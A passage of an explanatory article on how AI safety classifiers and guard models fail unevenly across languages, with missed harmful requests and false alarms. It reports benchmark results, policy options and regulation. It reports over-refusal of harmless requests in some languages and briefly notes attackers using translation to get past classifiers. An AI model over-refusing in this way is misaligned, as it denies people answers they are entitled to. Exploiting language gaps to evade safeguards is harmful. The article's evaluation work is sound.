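This thin record is weak evidence that translation and encoding are rare. A company can report only the misuse it detects, and investigators have nothing to start from when no layer flags a translated request. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel. The Talos logs don't depend on a company's own detection, but they come from people careless enough to leave them behind. The cases do show that many attackers currently have easier methods. Those attackers might turn to other languages if the easier methods stopped working.

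### What ordinary speakers lose

Someone who writes in Swahili because it is their first language gets whatever protection the classifier provides in Swahili. If the classifier misses a request about self-harm, the person may receive a dangerous answer that an English speaker would not. If it raises a false alarm over an ordinary question, the person doesn't get an answer. A missed request can also harm other people, such as when someone asks for help with a scam.

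People who mix languages can get worse answers even when a service blocks nothing. Yoo and colleagues gave six models harmless general-knowledge questions in several languages and in a mixture of ten. GPT-4o answered 89% correctly in English and 71% in the mixture, and Claude 3 Sonnet fell from 83% to 62%. Few people mix ten languages, so the drop for an everyday mix of Hindi and English would probably be smaller. A service that also blocks some of these harmless questions harms these users further.

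### One cause for both errors?

Researchers usually study false alarms as a problem of fairness and misses as a problem of security. In an October 2026 paper, Sabadin and colleagues argue that both happen because classifiers respond to the words in a message instead of what the message does. As a result, classifiers flag ordinary speech that resembles abuse and miss abuse phrased in unfamiliar words.

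Their best evidence for the first half of this argument concerns English. They cite research in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. Another study found that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, apparently because it scored friendly mock insults as if they were sincere. A shortage of training text can't easily explain these errors, since English has more of it than any other language.

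The evidence for missed requests comes mostly from speakers of low-resource languages, who are not the same people as those in the evidence for false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between the two groups is largely an inference. The overlap matters because raising a threshold to spare a dialect's speakers from false alarms also reduces their protection from abuse, and lowering it in a language the classifier handles poorly blocks more harmless speech.

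### Five systems in eleven languages

To test the argument, Sabadin and colleagues used the two sets of statements described earlier. One set was hateful but contained no slurs, and the other was harmless but worded similarly to hate speech. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the statements. Each language had about 140 hateful statements and between 882 and 973 harmless ones. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models, a toxicity classifier and a list of offensive words. In most languages, the guard models judged only a sample of the harmless statements.

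The standard for comparison was the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same statements. Because there were far more harmless statements than hateful ones, the researchers used balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful statements flagged + share of harmless statements passed) / 2

Someone who flagged everything or guessed at random would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Balanced accuracy equals AUC for a single yes-or-no decision, so the two are comparable. The comparison favours the systems, because AUC is unaffected by a badly chosen threshold. At its threshold of 0.5, PolyGuard flagged 99.3% of the hateful English statements but passed only 39.3% of the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.69, while its AUC was 0.87.

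The table gives results for the two larger guard models in six of the languages. "False alarms" and "misses" are percentages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: false alarms | Misses | AUC | PolyGuard 7B: false alarms | Misses | AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 60.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 30.5 | 9.3 | 0.81 | 63.5 | 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 30.3 | 12.1 | 0.80 | 63.0 | 5.0 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
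| Polish | 31.1 | 18.6 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 0.59 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored reliably lower than the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French. The French results are weak evidence in the models' favour, because the French annotators had labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless statements as hateful, which made their score easy to match.

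All three guard models performed close to chance on Arabic and romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters), although PolyGuard's 17 training languages include both. Native speakers had no such difficulty. The gap in AUC between the best and worst language also grew as the models improved, from 0.20 for the smallest guard model to 0.29 for Qwen3Guard 8B and 0.33 for PolyGuard. A company that upgraded its classifier because of a better average score could see little improvement for people who write in Arabic or romanised Hindi.

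The Hindi row shows why a company needs to publish both error rates. Both models had their lowest false alarm rate in Hindi, so a report on false alarms alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. But they also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They flagged less of both the hateful and the non-hateful text because they could hardly tell the two apart.

Measured error rates will differ somewhat between languages by chance. If a classifier had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and each had 100 test cases, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average 9.2 percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues estimated how large a gap chance would produce in their own data by repeatedly shuffling results between languages. They kept statements built from the same template together, because a model tends to get all of them right or all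 of them wrong.

| | Gap between best and worst language (points) | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, misses | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, false alarms | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| PolyGuard, misses | 39.3 | 12.7 |
| PolyGuard, false alarms | 12.3 | 12.6 |

The differences between languages in miss rates are real, but the differences in false alarm rates could be chance. This weakens the paper's claim that PolyGuard is worst for Arabic speakers on both measures. Arabic had PolyGuard's highest false alarm rate and second-highest miss rate, but its false alarm rate is not clearly different from those of other languages. It is safer to say that Arabic speakers had about as many false alarms as everyone else and much less protection.

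### What the test does not reach

In the test, five systems separated hateful statements from harmless look-alikes less well than people do. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained to recognise behaviour would do better and that its performance would vary less between languages, but they present both ideas as untested hypotheses. They know of no public collection of suitable test messages for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

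The evidence that reliance on words is the only cause is also incomplete. If it were, a guard model should struggle about equally in every language where hateful and harmless statements share vocabulary. But Qwen3Guard 8B had an AUC of 0.77 in Polish and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, which suggests that it often failed to understand the Hindi at all. Training it to recognise threats or demands for secrecy would not help much until it could read the language. Sabadin and colleagues accept that an approach focused on behaviour would still need data in each language.

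None of the 11 languages is low-resource in the usual sense, so the gaps could be wider in languages that are. The statements are short and built from templates, and the hateful ones use only about 20 templates per language.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the argument. Sabadin is the founder, chief executive and chief technology officer of Tuteliq, which develops systems to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations. Harding is a co-founder and its chief scientific officer, and Kingston, of the University of Lancashire, is a senior adviser. They disclosed these ties, tested no Tuteliq product and released their code and the results for every statement, so others can check the measurements. Their commercial interest matters more for their untested claim that behaviour is the better target.

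### Why blocking unfamiliar text is a poor remedy

A service could try to avoid misses by blocking anything its classifier finds strange. A common measure of strangeness is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 200 if it gives every token a probability of 1/200. A filter with a limit of 100 would pass the first text and block the second. This may stop strings of random-looking characters, but a model trained on little Bengali will also assign ordinary Bengali a high perplexity. The filter measures how much similar text the model was trained on, which is not necessarily related to harm.

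A filter that blocks unusual text would probably also block messages that mix languages. Yoo and colleagues describe mixing two languages as common in bilingual conversation, language teaching and working life, so most of the people blocked would be writing normally.

A low rate of unsafe answers can hide the same problem. Ning and colleagues gave models a vulnerability score in each of LinguaSafe's 12 languages, with lower scores meaning safer behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 13.95 in English and about half that in Arabic (6.97) and Thai (5.93). It scored 28.27 in Hungarian, which is in the same resource tier as Arabic and Thai, so the amount of web text in each language does not explain the pattern.

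A model can earn a low score by refusing more of everything. LinguaSafe therefore includes a separate measure based on harmless items that sound risky:

oversensitivity rate = (false alarm rate when judging text + refusal rate on harmless requests) / 2

A model that wrongly marks 20% of harmless items as harmful and refuses 10% of harmless requests has an oversensitivity rate of 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reportedly also refused more harmless requests in Arabic and Thai than in English. If so, some of its apparent safety in those languages came from refusing people with ordinary questions. Balanced training data, with forbidden and harmless examples in each language, is a more promising way to reduce misses without refusing more harmless requests.

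### The precedent on social media

Social media companies met the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2018 assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which found that Meta's moderation had failed to deal properly with content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified that content. Weak language coverage was only part of the failure in both countries.

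Chamisa (2026), writing for Global Voices, describes both kinds of error in Africa. Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, moderated TikTok videos in Kenya, many of them in languages he did not know. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had complained, and took it down if many people had reported it. This rule misses harm that no one reports and lets hostile users silence someone by complaining together.

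Jackson Busolo, a Kenyan who posts about politics in Swahili, lost his TikTok account in February 2025 and got it back on appeal. He never learned the reason for either decision, so his case isn't evidence that language was to blame. TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos in Kenya in the first quarter of 2025, but that total isn't evidence either, because it doesn't separate right decisions from wrong ones. TikTok declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover, so outsiders can't investigate further.

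Other users can see and report a public post on a social network, but normally nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot. If the classifier doesn't work in the language of the conversation, the chatbot service has fewer other signals to rely on than a social network does.

### Four policy choices

Sabadin and colleagues want companies to publish the rates of missed requests and false alarms for every language, along with the number of test cases and the gap expected by chance. Buyers could then avoid a classifier that fails their users, and speakers of each language could see how well it protects them. The main objection is that attackers could also use a list of weak languages. To address this, a company could give exact results to customers and auditors first and publish them after fixing the weaknesses, though speakers would then have to wait.

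Good disclosure also requires many test cases. If the normal error rate is 10%, a company needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language where the rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. Testing 200 forbidden and 200 harmless cases for each combination of five harm categories and 20 languages would take 40,000 cases.

Limiting a service to tested languages would stop companies from offering protection they have never measured. The limit is easiest to justify where mistakes are dangerous, such as in a government health service. Applied to every service, it would take a useful tool away from people who have few alternatives in their own language. It would also be hard to enforce on mixed or transliterated messages, which language identification often mislabels. A less drastic option is to keep the service open and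 tell users which languages the company has tested. Sabadin and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases in poorly covered languages to human reviewers who speak them. They also warn against treating an absence of flags in such a language as evidence that nothing harmful happened.

The other choices depend on **funding native-speaker testing**, because a company can't disclose or act on results that nobody has. Such testing is also feasible. In the review by Mustafa and Wu, nine of the ten general-ability test sets focused on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety sets, so researchers already have ways to collect native text in these languages, but safety testing has lagged behind. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, argues that money for data is not enough and that communities should decide how others collect, label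 and use their language. She points to Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers that already works this way. Local control would probably slow the work, but communities could also catch the imported harm categories and bad translations that distort many existing tests.

**Accept more false alarms for the gravest harms.** Suppose a classifier gives a request a probability *p* of being forbidden, a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. Flagging the request is worthwhile if the expected cost of letting it through is greater:

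*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed request and a false alarm do equal harm, a classifier should block a request when the probability that it violates the policy is above 0.5. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.01. This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for biological weapons than for insults. Anthropic has followed this approach with Fable 5, whose safeguards restrict a wide range of biology that could be used for good or harm.

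False alarms harm people doing legitimate work that resembles dangerous work. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The company proposes giving trusted users access after checking who they are and where they work. That should help researchers at well-known institutions more than those at small or little-known ones.

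The formula also depends on a score meaning the same thing in every language, which is often untrue. A company that accepts more false alarms for grave harms therefore needs to check how those false alarms are distributed across languages, and it has much less reason to be as strict about everyday topics.

### Does any law require multilingual testing?

According to Olofsson, no major jurisdiction would stop a company from deploying a high-risk AI system that is reliable in one language and unreliable in another. She notes that the EU's AI Act does not require a system to perform equally well in all the languages of the people it serves. South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's AI treaty do not address the question either.

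Chamisa sees more potential in existing European law. The AI Act requires representative training data, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires companies to explain moderation decisions to the users affected. Chamisa argues that a company can't explain a decision properly if its system could not identify the language of the post. Regulators might accept that argument, but it is an interpretation of general duties.

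The Digital Services Act contains one duty specifically about language, in Article 42, which requires the largest platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. The article sets no minimum standard of accuracy, and it was written for platforms that host users' posts. It does not cover Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, because they are not official EU languages.
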